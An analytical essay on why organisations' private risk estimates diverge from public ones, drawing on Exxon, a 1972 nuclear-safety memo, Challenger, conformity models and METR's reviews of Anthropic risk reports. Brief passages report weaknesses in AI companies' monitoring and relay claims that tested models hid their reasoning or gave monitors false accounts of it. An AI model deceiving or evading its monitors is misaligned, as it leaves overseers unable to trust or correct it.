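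PIK, the Potsdam climate institute where Rahmstorf works, quotes Supran in its announcement, *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*. He says Exxon publicly exaggerated uncertainties, criticised climate models and feigned ignorance about whether human-caused warming would ever be measurable. ExxonMobil has maintained that such accusations are false.

The test for a gap is whether the company claimed more uncertainty in public than its scientists reported internally. The accuracy of their projections is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because someone can be right about the temperature in 2020 and still have been quite unsure in 1982, as many climate scientists were. The ice age is a better example because it doesn't depend on hindsight. The scientists had rejected the idea, but by Supran's account the company continued to raise it in public.

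Exxon also hid little about the climate itself. Academics were publishing similar projections, and the company's scientists published some of their own work in journals. But the public didn't know that Exxon's experts agreed with the academics, and saying so would have been a persuasive admission against interest. The unravelling argument assumes that people notice when a company stays silent, which is harder when the company keeps making other public statements, as Exxon did.

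Cases like these can't show how common concealment is, because reporters and lawyers search archives for hidden danger. When a firm's internal memos match its press releases, they rarely lead to a lawsuit or a news story.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outsiders waited eight years for the reactor figures and decades for Exxon's memos. Some AI companies now show unpublished evidence to an outside group within weeks, so the group can compare the private and public versions while both are still current.

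Anthropic publishes some unfavorable findings about itself. Its 186-page risk report of August 2026 covered February to July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that one of its safety classifiers had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

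Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

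The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted this safeguard too much, as the theory predicts when a firm chooses what to show. This made little difference to the overall rating because METR wasn't relying on the monitoring. The same weakness would matter much more with a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

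Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes that didn't affect its conclusions. That counts in the company's favour, because the review was unflattering. But a veto right is a problem even if a company never uses it, because a vetoed review wouldn't appear, so readers can't tell whether the published ones are a fair sample.

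Two weeks later METR published two more documents, this time heavily redacted, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

These documents also allow an almost word-for-word comparison of a public estimate with a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described AI as having sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated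 from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The public sentence was an honest report of the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, which can be the important part near a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This gap was much smaller than those at the Atomic Energy Commission or Exxon, but it is better documented than most because the same company answered the same question twice at about the same time.

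### Vouching for what stays hidden

METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This partly restores the premise that fails in Dye's model, because readers who can't see the evidence can still learn whether it exists and whether it matters to the findings.

The arrangement can also clear a company of suspicion. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March, Anthropic let it read five passages removed from the public version. Readers who trust METR needn't assume the worst about such redactions. Its November assessment makes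 the earlier assurance more believable, because METR evidently doesn't give it to everyone.

But this replaces trust in the company with trust in the evaluator. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that the November redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Ajeya Cotra, who worked on one of METR's other investigations, had objected to this kind of dependence in September. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She also thinks AI companies' current safety claims are too vague for an auditor, or anyone else,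 to verify or disprove.

### Good reasons for secrecy

Cotra allows for redactions, and some are clearly justified. Nobody should publish a transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more contagious, or a list of ways to evade a company's monitoring. The examples that Anthropic withheld from its August report may have been similar. An attacker could use a detailed account of how a monitor fails, and so could a misaligned model that encountered it in its training data.

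Anthropic gave a different reason in November, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. Someone who fears a race to build more powerful AI has reason to want those details kept secret, but so does a shareholder, so readers can't tell from the redactions which motive was behind them.

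Even a company that withholds evidence only for honest reasons will withhold more when the news is bad. If tests show that a model is useless to a bioterrorist, the company can publish nearly everything, because the results contain little hazardous detail. If the model is very helpful, the transcripts are dangerous and the company has to keep them secret. Likewise, a company can publish more about a monitor that works than about one that doesn't. Readers should therefore treat a large redaction as a warning, without assuming that anyone is behaving badly.

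These reasons also apply much more to details than to estimates. A company can say how often its monitor fails without revealing how it fails. Anthropic had already announced that the speed-up was significant, so it is hard to see what a competitor could have built from knowing that the company thought a factor above two was plausible.

### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes some of these choices away from the companies. It applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish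 summaries of these risk assessments, including the results and how involved outside evaluators were. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

This mainly restores the premise that the audience knows the evidence exists. A large developer has to say how it looks for evidence and summarise what it found, so it can't leave people wondering whether it looked. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. In the reactor example, this is like the share of firms that hold a certificate rising from half to 90%.

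SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. That only weakly supports the premise that nobody can fake the evidence, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in more than $500 million.

SB 53 requires less public disclosure about models that a company uses only internally. Developers send summaries of their risk assessments for these models to the Office of Emergency Services, but the public can't see them. This omission is becoming more important because companies may use models to speed up their research long before anyone outside hears of them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier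 compliance framework", with no binding commitments on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of the law than the one that passed.

SB 53 also does not tell developers which tests to run. If it only required companies to publish the results they had, it would reward those that ran few tests. It reduces this problem by requiring a framework for assessing risk. But each developer writes its own framework, so a developer could choose a test as lenient as the reactor firm's, publish the result truthfully, and comply in full.

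## How an organisation comes to hold more than one estimate

Anthropic's confidential report gave a single central figure for how much AI was speeding up its research, so it was easy to compare with the public one. Few organisations have a single private estimate, because their engineers, managers and lawyers disagree about the danger. Anyone who claims that a company "privately believes" something therefore has to decide whose view counts as the company's.

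Suppose a reactor company employs 100 people. Ten safety analysts have studied the cooling system and put the chance of a serious accident over the reactor's lifetime at 20%. Eighty other employees, who mostly go by what they hear in casual conversation, would say 3%. The ten managers who decide what to build would say 0.5%. The company tells the public that the risk is 1%.

| Candidate for the company's internal estimate | Its value | The public figure of 1% |
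| --- | --- | --- |
| Median of all staff | 3% | understates it by a factor of 3 |
| Analysts closest to the evidence | 20% | understates it by a factor of 20 |
| Managers who make the decisions | 0.5% | overstates it by a factor of 2 |

The choice of which staff member's estimate to compare with the company's public statement even changes whether the statement appears to understate or overstate the risk. A critic and a defender of the company could therefore both quote its staff accurately and still disagree.

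A small faction can't shift the median estimate much, but the median gives an accountant's guess the same weight as an analyst's. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous the reactor is should care most about the analysts' estimates, although these may be biased if the analysts built the reactor themselves or spent years looking only for faults. The managers approved the statement, so their estimates seem the natural ones to use when judging whether the company deceived anyone, but managers could then protect the company from a finding of deception by never asking the analysts what they had found.

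### Group belief and group lies

In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey works out what it takes for a company to lie. If the tobacco company Philip Morris lied about the safety of cigarettes, the company must in some sense have believed they weren't safe.

One older theory is that a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to accept. Lackey objects that this theory would count some lies as sincere statements. A tobacco company's board could vote to accept that smoking is safe, and the company's advertisements saying so would then be sincere, whatever the directors privately believed. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, replies that her argument isn't decisive.

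Lackey holds that a group believes something if and only if a significant percentage of its "operative members" believe it and their combined grounds for believing it are not "substantively incoherent". Operative members are the people responsible for what the group believes.

If the operative members of the reactor company are its ten managers, the company believes that the risk is below 1%, and its announcement slightly overstates the risk. If the ten analysts are operative members too, half of the members who count think the risk is below 1% and half think it is far above 1%. The definition doesn't specify what percentage of operative members is significant, but if half is enough, the company holds both beliefs at once.

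The second condition can be hard to apply. Suppose half the managers of an AI company think a model is safe because it is too weak to do much harm, and the other half because their monitoring would catch any harmful behaviour. These reasons are compatible, so the company believes that the model is safe. When a stronger model arrives, the first group's reason no longer applies but the second group's does, and it is unclear whether the company should still believe its model is safe. The review of *The Epistemology of Groups* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* makes this objection with an example about national security advisers who predict stability for different reasons.

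A group can also reach different answers from the same opinions, depending on how it votes. Suppose three members of a safety committee agree that a reactor is dangerous if the main pump is likely to fail and the backup would fail with it. One member accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each point gets two votes, so a committee that votes point by point concludes that the reactor is dangerous. If it votes directly on the conclusion, it decides by two to one that the reactor is safe. Lackey rejects theories that derive a group's belief from point-by-point votes, because a company could pick the voting rule that produced the belief it wanted. The Notre Dame reviewer answers that a company couldn't do that if its charter fixed the rule in advance.

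Lackey treats statements differently from beliefs, because an organisation can authorise someone to speak for it but nobody can believe something on another person's behalf. A company can therefore lie even when none of its members does. A press officer is honest if she believes the "1%" she reads out, but the company lies through her if its operative members think the figure is false and intend to deceive the public. A researcher who compared her public and private estimates would find no gap.

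Graf (2021), reviewing *The Epistemology of Groups*, doubts that the book's account extends beyond small groups, such as committees, whose members could pool all their evidence. A space agency or an AI company with thousands of employees is very different from such a group. For these organisations, reporting who held which estimate is usually more informative than arguing about what the organisation believed.

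### What happens to a number on the way up

The managers in the example estimate the risk at 0.5%, although their own analysts estimate it at 20%. One explanation is that the analysts never told the managers about the higher estimate.

An employer often can't tell directly whether an analyst has done careful work. He can compare her answer with her supervisor's impression, since two people who look hard at the same reactor should arrive at similar figures. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that such subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion. An analyst who finds a risk of 8% but suspects that her supervisor has 2% in mind will be tempted to report something nearer to 2%. She needn't be timid or dishonest by nature, because the pay scheme rewards agreement as well as effort. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give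 up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest.

The problem should be worse for catastrophic risks. A firm can't usefully pay an analyst according to how many meltdowns occur, as it might pay a salesman according to his sales, so it has to rely on someone's opinion of her work. The pressure can also push estimates up or down, depending on what the supervisor believes. An analyst whose supervisor is convinced that disaster is coming has a reason to report a 20% chance when she has found 8%.

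This isn't inevitable. Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and truthful reports from the worker in Prendergast's setting. Their result doesn't establish whether reactor builders or AI companies pay anyone this way.

Small distortions add up when a report passes through several people. Suppose an engineer privately puts a risk at 10% and each layer passes on two thirds of the figure it believes:

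- The engineer tells her section head 6.7%.
- The section head believes 6.7% and tells the director 4.4%.
- The director believes 4.4% and tells the chief executive 3%.

The chief executive announces a risk of 3% and sincerely believes it, so a leaked diary would show that he wasn't lying. But the public figure is less than a third of the engineer's estimate, even though no one who passed the estimate on cut it by more than a third.

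The losses accumulate only because each person takes the report from the level below at face value. A section head who knew that engineers cut their figures by a third would multiply by one and a half and recover the original 10%, much as the sophisticated listeners in Kartik's model see through an exaggeration. Managers presumably make some corrections like this. But they can't easily do so for a subordinate whose habits they don't know, and they may not want to if they prefer the lower figure.

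### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and added his own appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

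People usually retell this as engineers against managers, but the engineers disagreed among themselves too. Feynman gave separate figures for the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source | Estimate | Multiple of management's figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | about 330 |
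| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 1,000 to 2,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers probably knew the engine best, but they also worked for the company that sold it. Their estimate was proportionally closer to management's than to the Marshall engineers'. The gap between management's estimate and that of "those closest to the evidence" is therefore a factor of ten if Rocketdyne's engineers count as closest, and several hundred if Marshall's do instead.

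Modest shading of a risk estimate by each layer of management can't account for a factor of 1,000. If each layer cut the figure by a third, it would take about 17 layers to get from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. With only three layers, each would have to divide the figure by ten, which is too large a cut to be tactful softening.

Management seems to have reached its estimate another way. The range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets and found that 121 had failed. Feynman thought that, with great care, a solid-fuel rocket might fail slightly less than once in 100 flights, and each shuttle had two of them. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets carried no crew. They wrote in 1985 that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought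 to be, in which case management had mistaken a target for an estimate.

Managers could also point to a run of successful flights, including some in which hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The designers had never intended the rings to erode. In one case the erosion went a third of the way through the radius. Since a ring had failed in a test only when cut a full radius deep, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam had cracked a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam shouldn't have cracked at all.

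The same thing happened with the engines. NASA had originally required test engines to run without failure for twice the time it certified. After cracks turned up in turbine blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds of full power, the limit for the blades became 1,375 seconds. Some officials then proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, which would have meant that no engine had ever failed.

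The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argues that each anomaly people at NASA and its contractor accepted came to seem normal, so the next one had to be worse to alarm them, and that they were not knowingly risking lives. An estimate of risk can fall a long way like this without anyone distorting a report.

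The shuttle's 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster were poor evidence for the lower figure. The chance of 24 successes in a row was about 79% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000. Someone who had considered the two figures equally likely before those flights should afterwards have given the lower one a probability of about 56%. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which fits the higher figure far better.

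That record shows who was right, but not whether management was sincere. Feynman gave two possible explanations for management's figure. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its perfection to keep its funding, or the managers may have "sincerely believed it to be true", which would imply an almost incredible failure to communicate with their engineers. If the first explanation is correct, the managers privately estimated a higher risk than they announced. If the second is correct, they announced their actual estimate, which was wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

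Christa McAuliffe's presence on board is some evidence that NASA's managers sincerely believed the shuttle was safe. She was a schoolteacher, and NASA had promoted her flight heavily. Managers who privately expected to lose one flight in 100 would have been risking a public disaster for publicity. People do take such risks, but the decision to fly her is easier to understand if the managers thought the shuttle was about as safe as an airliner.

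Bénabou's *Groupthink* models how a whole organisation could come to believe something comfortable. People in the model get pleasure or dread from thinking about their future, so they are tempted to forget or explain away bad news. Denial spreads when it harms others, because the harm makes the truth more painful for them to face. If an engineer's colleagues ignore a fault and keep flying, her own prospects get worse, and she is more tempted to deny the fault too. The model shows that sincere mass denial is possible, but not that it happened at NASA.

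The engineers' figures also deserve some suspicion. Feynman collected several of them in informal interviews after the Challenger disaster in January 1986, when engineers may have remembered being more worried before the accident than they had been. But NASA had already argued in writing against relying on the record of uncrewed rockets in February 1985, so hindsight doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

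### The Hanauer memo

On September 20, 1972, Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, sent colleagues what he called "an idea to kick around". Some American reactors relied on pressure suppression, in which steam from a broken pipe condenses as it passes through a pool of water or over ice. This allowed a smaller and weaker containment building. *Pressure-Suppression Containments* (Hanauer, 1972) recommended that the Commission discourage such designs and, after some later date, stop accepting them for new construction permits.

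Hanauer pointed out that the staff had recently re-examined ten-year-old tests by General Electric and concluded that both the company and the Commission had been misinterpreting them. Five valves at a plant called Quad Cities 2 had also stuck partly open, and the indicators meant to reveal this had failed. Steam leaking through an open valve could bypass the water and put too much pressure on the building. Hanauer granted that the designs had some safety advantages but thought the disadvantages outweighed them.

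Joseph Hendrie, then a deputy director, replied five days later. Hendrie (1972) wrote that banning pressure suppression was attractive "in some ways" because conventional "dry" containments were simpler. But he wrote that the whole industry and its regulators had accepted pressure suppression, and that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". He added that it would throw doubt on plants already running and cause more turmoil than he could stand thinking about.

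In his note, Hendrie agreed that the idea of a ban had attractions but objected to what it would do. This doesn't quite support the description by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, which says he "essentially agreed" with Hanauer and rejected the ban only to save the industry. Neither man gave a probability of an accident, so the exchange provides no private estimate to compare with the Commission's public position. Hendrie might have thought the containments dangerous and put the industry first, or he might equally have thought them adequate and a ban not worth the disruption.

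In 2011 he told the Center for Public Integrity that there had been "some serious questions" about pressure suppression, but that it had seemed in many ways a good method of handling an accident. He said a ban would have torn up more of the regulatory structure than was justified. This supports the second reading, but he was 85, had since chaired the agency that took over reactor regulation, and had reason to defend his decision at a time when three reactors at Fukushima were in danger of meltdown.

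The memo does establish that a senior official had a lower opinion of these containments than their licences implied. He may not have been the only dissenter. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) quotes the campaigner Daniel Ford, who told the Commission's hearings a month earlier that many people at its nuclear laboratories disagreed with its official position on reactor safety. Ford opposed the Commission, so his claim about how many disagreed needs the same caution as NIRS's reading of the memo.

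In 1986 the nuclear official Harold Denton gave utility executives a much more alarming number, about a 90% chance that the Mark I, one of General Electric's pressure-suppression containments, would fail under accident conditions. That is the chance of failure once a severe accident has begun. Research by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on one such plant found that a core melt was relatively unlikely, but that a large one could severely challenge the containment. If the chance of a melt were 1 in 10,000 a year, a 90% failure rate would make the chance of a melt and a containment failure about 1 in 11,000 a year. An official could believe that a melt was this unlikely and that the containment would probably fail in one, and still call the plant safe without contradicting himself.

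The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) says it obtained the two notes and released them in October 1972, but senators were still asking Hendrie to explain them in 1980. In a letter to one senator, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980), he complained that critics had misread other notes he wrote in those years. He had written those notes for colleagues who knew the background, and they were often cryptic, with some "wry humor" and bad temper.

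An official who has been through that may telephone next time. So may a company's engineer whose lawyer has warned her that an email containing "20%" could be shown to a jury. The figure is then passed up by word of mouth, if at all, and a manager can truthfully testify that he never received it. A lack of warnings in the archives is therefore weak evidence that nobody was worried. Written warnings can mislead too, because some people write them mainly to protect themselves. Few people will look up a memo that exaggerated the risk if nothing goes wrong, but if something does, the memo shows that its author spoke up.

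### Doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* on November 24 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

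Although two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, it is very few for a survey. Suppose the two companies had 5,000 researchers and engineers between them. If 500 of them were seriously worried and one in 20 of those talked to a reporter, she would have 25 worried sources. She would have the same number if 2,500 were worried and one in 100 of those talked. She couldn't tell from the count alone whether a tenth of the staff was worried or half.

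Worried people probably talk to reporters more readily than contented people do, which would make the staff look more alarmed than they are. But employees also risk their jobs by talking, and Anthropic's shares had started trading that month, so many alarmed employees may have kept quiet. The sources described their colleagues' views as well as their own, which makes the report stronger evidence than 25 private opinions would be, although people tend to know colleagues who think as they do.

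Some of the sources had direct knowledge of what releasing the models could do, so they may be among the people closest to the evidence. That matters more than their number when judging how dangerous the models are. However, Mills gives no probabilities, and "too unsafe to release" could describe either a model that might help thousands of people commit fraud or one that might kill everyone.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputes that staff hold these doubts. The replies don't contradict the doubts either, since the models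 in question were still unreleased and Anthropic's alignment lead had already written publicly that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. On that evidence, staff and management may disagree more about what to do next than about whether there is a danger.

Several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks are. Jacob Coxon made a different accusation, that senior people play down in the press the fear they express in private. An executive who is out of touch believes his own reassurances, so the two accusations can't both be true of the same executive at the same time, though they could be true of different ones. An executive who doesn't know what his researchers have found needs to hear from them directly, but if he already knows, another briefing won't change what he tells the public.

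## Staying silent because colleagues are silent

An executive may not know how worried his researchers are because they never tell him, and they may never have told each other either. An engineer who thinks the risk of catastrophe is high may say nothing in a meeting because nobody else seems concerned. If her colleagues are silent for the same reason, they are all alarmed without knowing that the others are too.

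The economist Timur Kuran developed a theory of this kind of silence to explain revolutions that took everyone by surprise. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification, which means responding to social pressure by publicly expressing a view one doesn't hold. He later used the term knowledge falsification for misrepresenting what one knows, which is closer to what an expert does when she misreports a risk estimate. But the two usually go together, because a researcher who admits that she sees a 20% chance of catastrophe will soon have to explain why she is still building the technology.

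In Kuran's model in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), people weigh three things before they speak: their effect on the decision, what others will think of them, and the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. One researcher among thousands hardly affects what her company builds, so she mostly weighs her reputation against that discomfort. The effect on her reputation depends on how many people take each side, so stating a 20% chance of catastrophe is awkward when nobody else does and gets easier as more people do.

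### Mistaken about each other

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group hold a view while believing that most of the others don't. For example, ten researchers might each privately put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% but believe that the other nine would say 1%. So nobody brings it up, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation of that belief.

People can also conform when they know what their colleagues think. The ten researchers might all know that their colleagues say 20% over a drink, and still keep quiet at work because the director dislikes hearing it. Publishing an anonymous poll of the team should get them talking if they were in pluralistic ignorance, but in this case they would learn nothing new and stay quiet.

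Learning from others changes a person's private estimate. A newcomer might estimate the risk at 20% but find that ten capable colleagues seem unconcerned. She may reasonably suspect that they know something she doesn't and lower her estimate to 5%. If she then says "5%" publicly, she is being sincere, but she lowered her estimate because of a silence that contained no information about the risk. A habit of hiding estimates can therefore lead newer members of a group to sincerely believe the risk is low.

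### One missing voice

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how to calculate how many people in such a group will speak up. His model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. At that number, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her.

Kuran's trade-off between standing and discomfort produces thresholds of this kind. Suppose there are ten researchers, and anyone who speaks incurs a penalty of 1 for each colleague who is still silent. One researcher values honesty at 9, the next at 8, and so on down to 0. The first will speak even if all nine others are silent, and the second will speak once one colleague has. The thresholds therefore run from 0 to 9, and each new speaker prompts the next until all ten are speaking.

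Now suppose the researcher with a threshold of 1 takes out a mortgage, and the value she places on honesty falls from 8 to 7. Her threshold rises to 2.

| Researchers already speaking | Number willing to speak, original thresholds | Number willing to speak, after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

One researcher speaks and nobody follows. The number who state their estimate publicly has fallen from ten to one, although all ten still put the risk at 20% and the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

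Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot. If their thresholds run from 0 to 99, all of them riot, but if the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2, only one person would. He imagined newspapers reporting "a crowd of radicals" in the first case and a "demented troublemaker" among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

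People's thresholds for speaking out also depend on what they could lose. A researcher who privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% but whose visa depends on her job may wait until eight colleagues have spoken, while a wealthy colleague who puts it at 5% speaks first. The order in which people come forward is therefore a poor guide to who is most worried.

The theory also predicts the reverse, a sudden end to the silence. For years, only one of the ten researchers might voice worry openly, and everyone might regard that person as a crank. Then the colleague with the mortgage gets a job offer elsewhere, her threshold falls back to 1, and within days all ten are saying "20%". There was no new evidence, and private interviews before and after would have found the same ten estimates, but an observer would naturally suppose that something had convinced them. Kuran drew the same lesson from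 the fall of communism in 1989, arguing in *Now out of Never* that East Europeans who hid their antipathy to their governments had misled everyone, "including themselves", about the chance of a successful uprising.

A theory that predicts surprises is hard to test, since almost any sudden change in public opinion will seem to fit it afterwards. Testing it requires evidence of what people privately thought beforehand.

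The example's extreme fragility also depends on people following their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people sometimes act on impulse, more often when they are close to their threshold. At the lower of the two noise levels they mostly use, in a group of ten with one speaker, each person with a threshold of 2 has about a 12% chance of speaking anyway in each round. The stalled group has two such people, so if the first speaker keeps going, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of them joins him within ten rounds. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little of this randomness made outcomes much more predictable, especially in large groups.

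In a company with thousands of employees, one person's silence probably can't keep so many people quiet for years. If they do stay quiet, either most of them would lose a lot by speaking or most of them aren't very worried.

### Students who think others will read their answers

Kuran's theory requires people to say different things when others can hear them. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, tested this on 1,699 undergraduates at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses, in three rounds from 2019 to 2023. The students rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements on sensitive subjects such as reparations for slavery and less sensitive ones such as abolishing the penny. Braghieri promised complete anonymity to a randomly chosen group and told the rest that about 200 fellow students would see their individual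 answers. In San Diego, he also showed the second group their own names on the screen.

Students who expected an audience gave answers slightly closer to what was acceptable on campus. The shift was about 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of a point on the scale, and answers to less sensitive questions barely changed. The shift was nearly twice as large in Braghieri (2021), an earlier version with only the first 2019 round.

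Much more information was lost than the small shift suggests. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure* that public statements were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones. Braghieri measured this by how well a student's answers predicted other facts about the student. Given one Democrat and one non-Democrat, someone could identify the Democrat about 82% of the time from their private answers and about 75% of the time from their public ones. The figures were 83% and 73% for telling apart students who had and hadn't offered money to a group that supports transgender athletes, and guessing would be right half the time in both cases.

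Listeners lose information when some people shade their answers more than others. They can correct for shading when everyone does it equally, as in Kartik's model. But if only some AI researchers halve their estimates in public, an answer of 5% could come from a researcher who means it or from one who privately thinks 10%. In the experiment, independents and Republicans shifted their answers more than Democrats did, so the campus looked more united in public than it was.

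A separate group of 656 students tried to infer their peers' private views. When Braghieri didn't draw attention to social pressure, they tended to take public answers at face value. When he asked them to estimate the private answers directly, they tended to overestimate how much their peers had distorted their public ones. Listeners may do better when the pressure is obvious. In two online discussion experiments, *Deliberative Discourse and Information Transmission Under Social Pressure* found that observers judged private opinion most accurately when the social incentives were strongest. This helps people listening to AI researchers only modestly, because there is disagreement about which way the pressure runs.

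Braghieri's students also had to answer, whereas an expert can stay silent. Two experiments he describes come closer to Kuran's question. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found that young men in Saudi Arabia underestimated how many of their peers supported women working outside the home. Once married men learned the true figure, they became more willing to let their wives do so. This is good evidence of pluralistic ignorance, because correcting the mistake changed what people did. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin found that Donald Trump's rise and 2016 victory made Americans more willing to express anti-immigration views publicly. They suggested that the election had revealed how common such views already were.

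### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation offers a chance to look for a cascade among AI researchers. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had left Anthropic that day. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He also urged other researchers to consider taking "this moment to call for different conditions" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), in effect asking them to speak up together.

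Evan Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon posted about the fear that executives express in private, judging by the timestamps on the posts Zeteo collected. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

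Hubinger's figure is for the coming decade, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, which he reviewed and which rated the risk from the models then in use as very low. VandeHei and Allen (2026) made the same distinction about the September warnings in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, noting that nobody was calling AI an imminent high-level threat.

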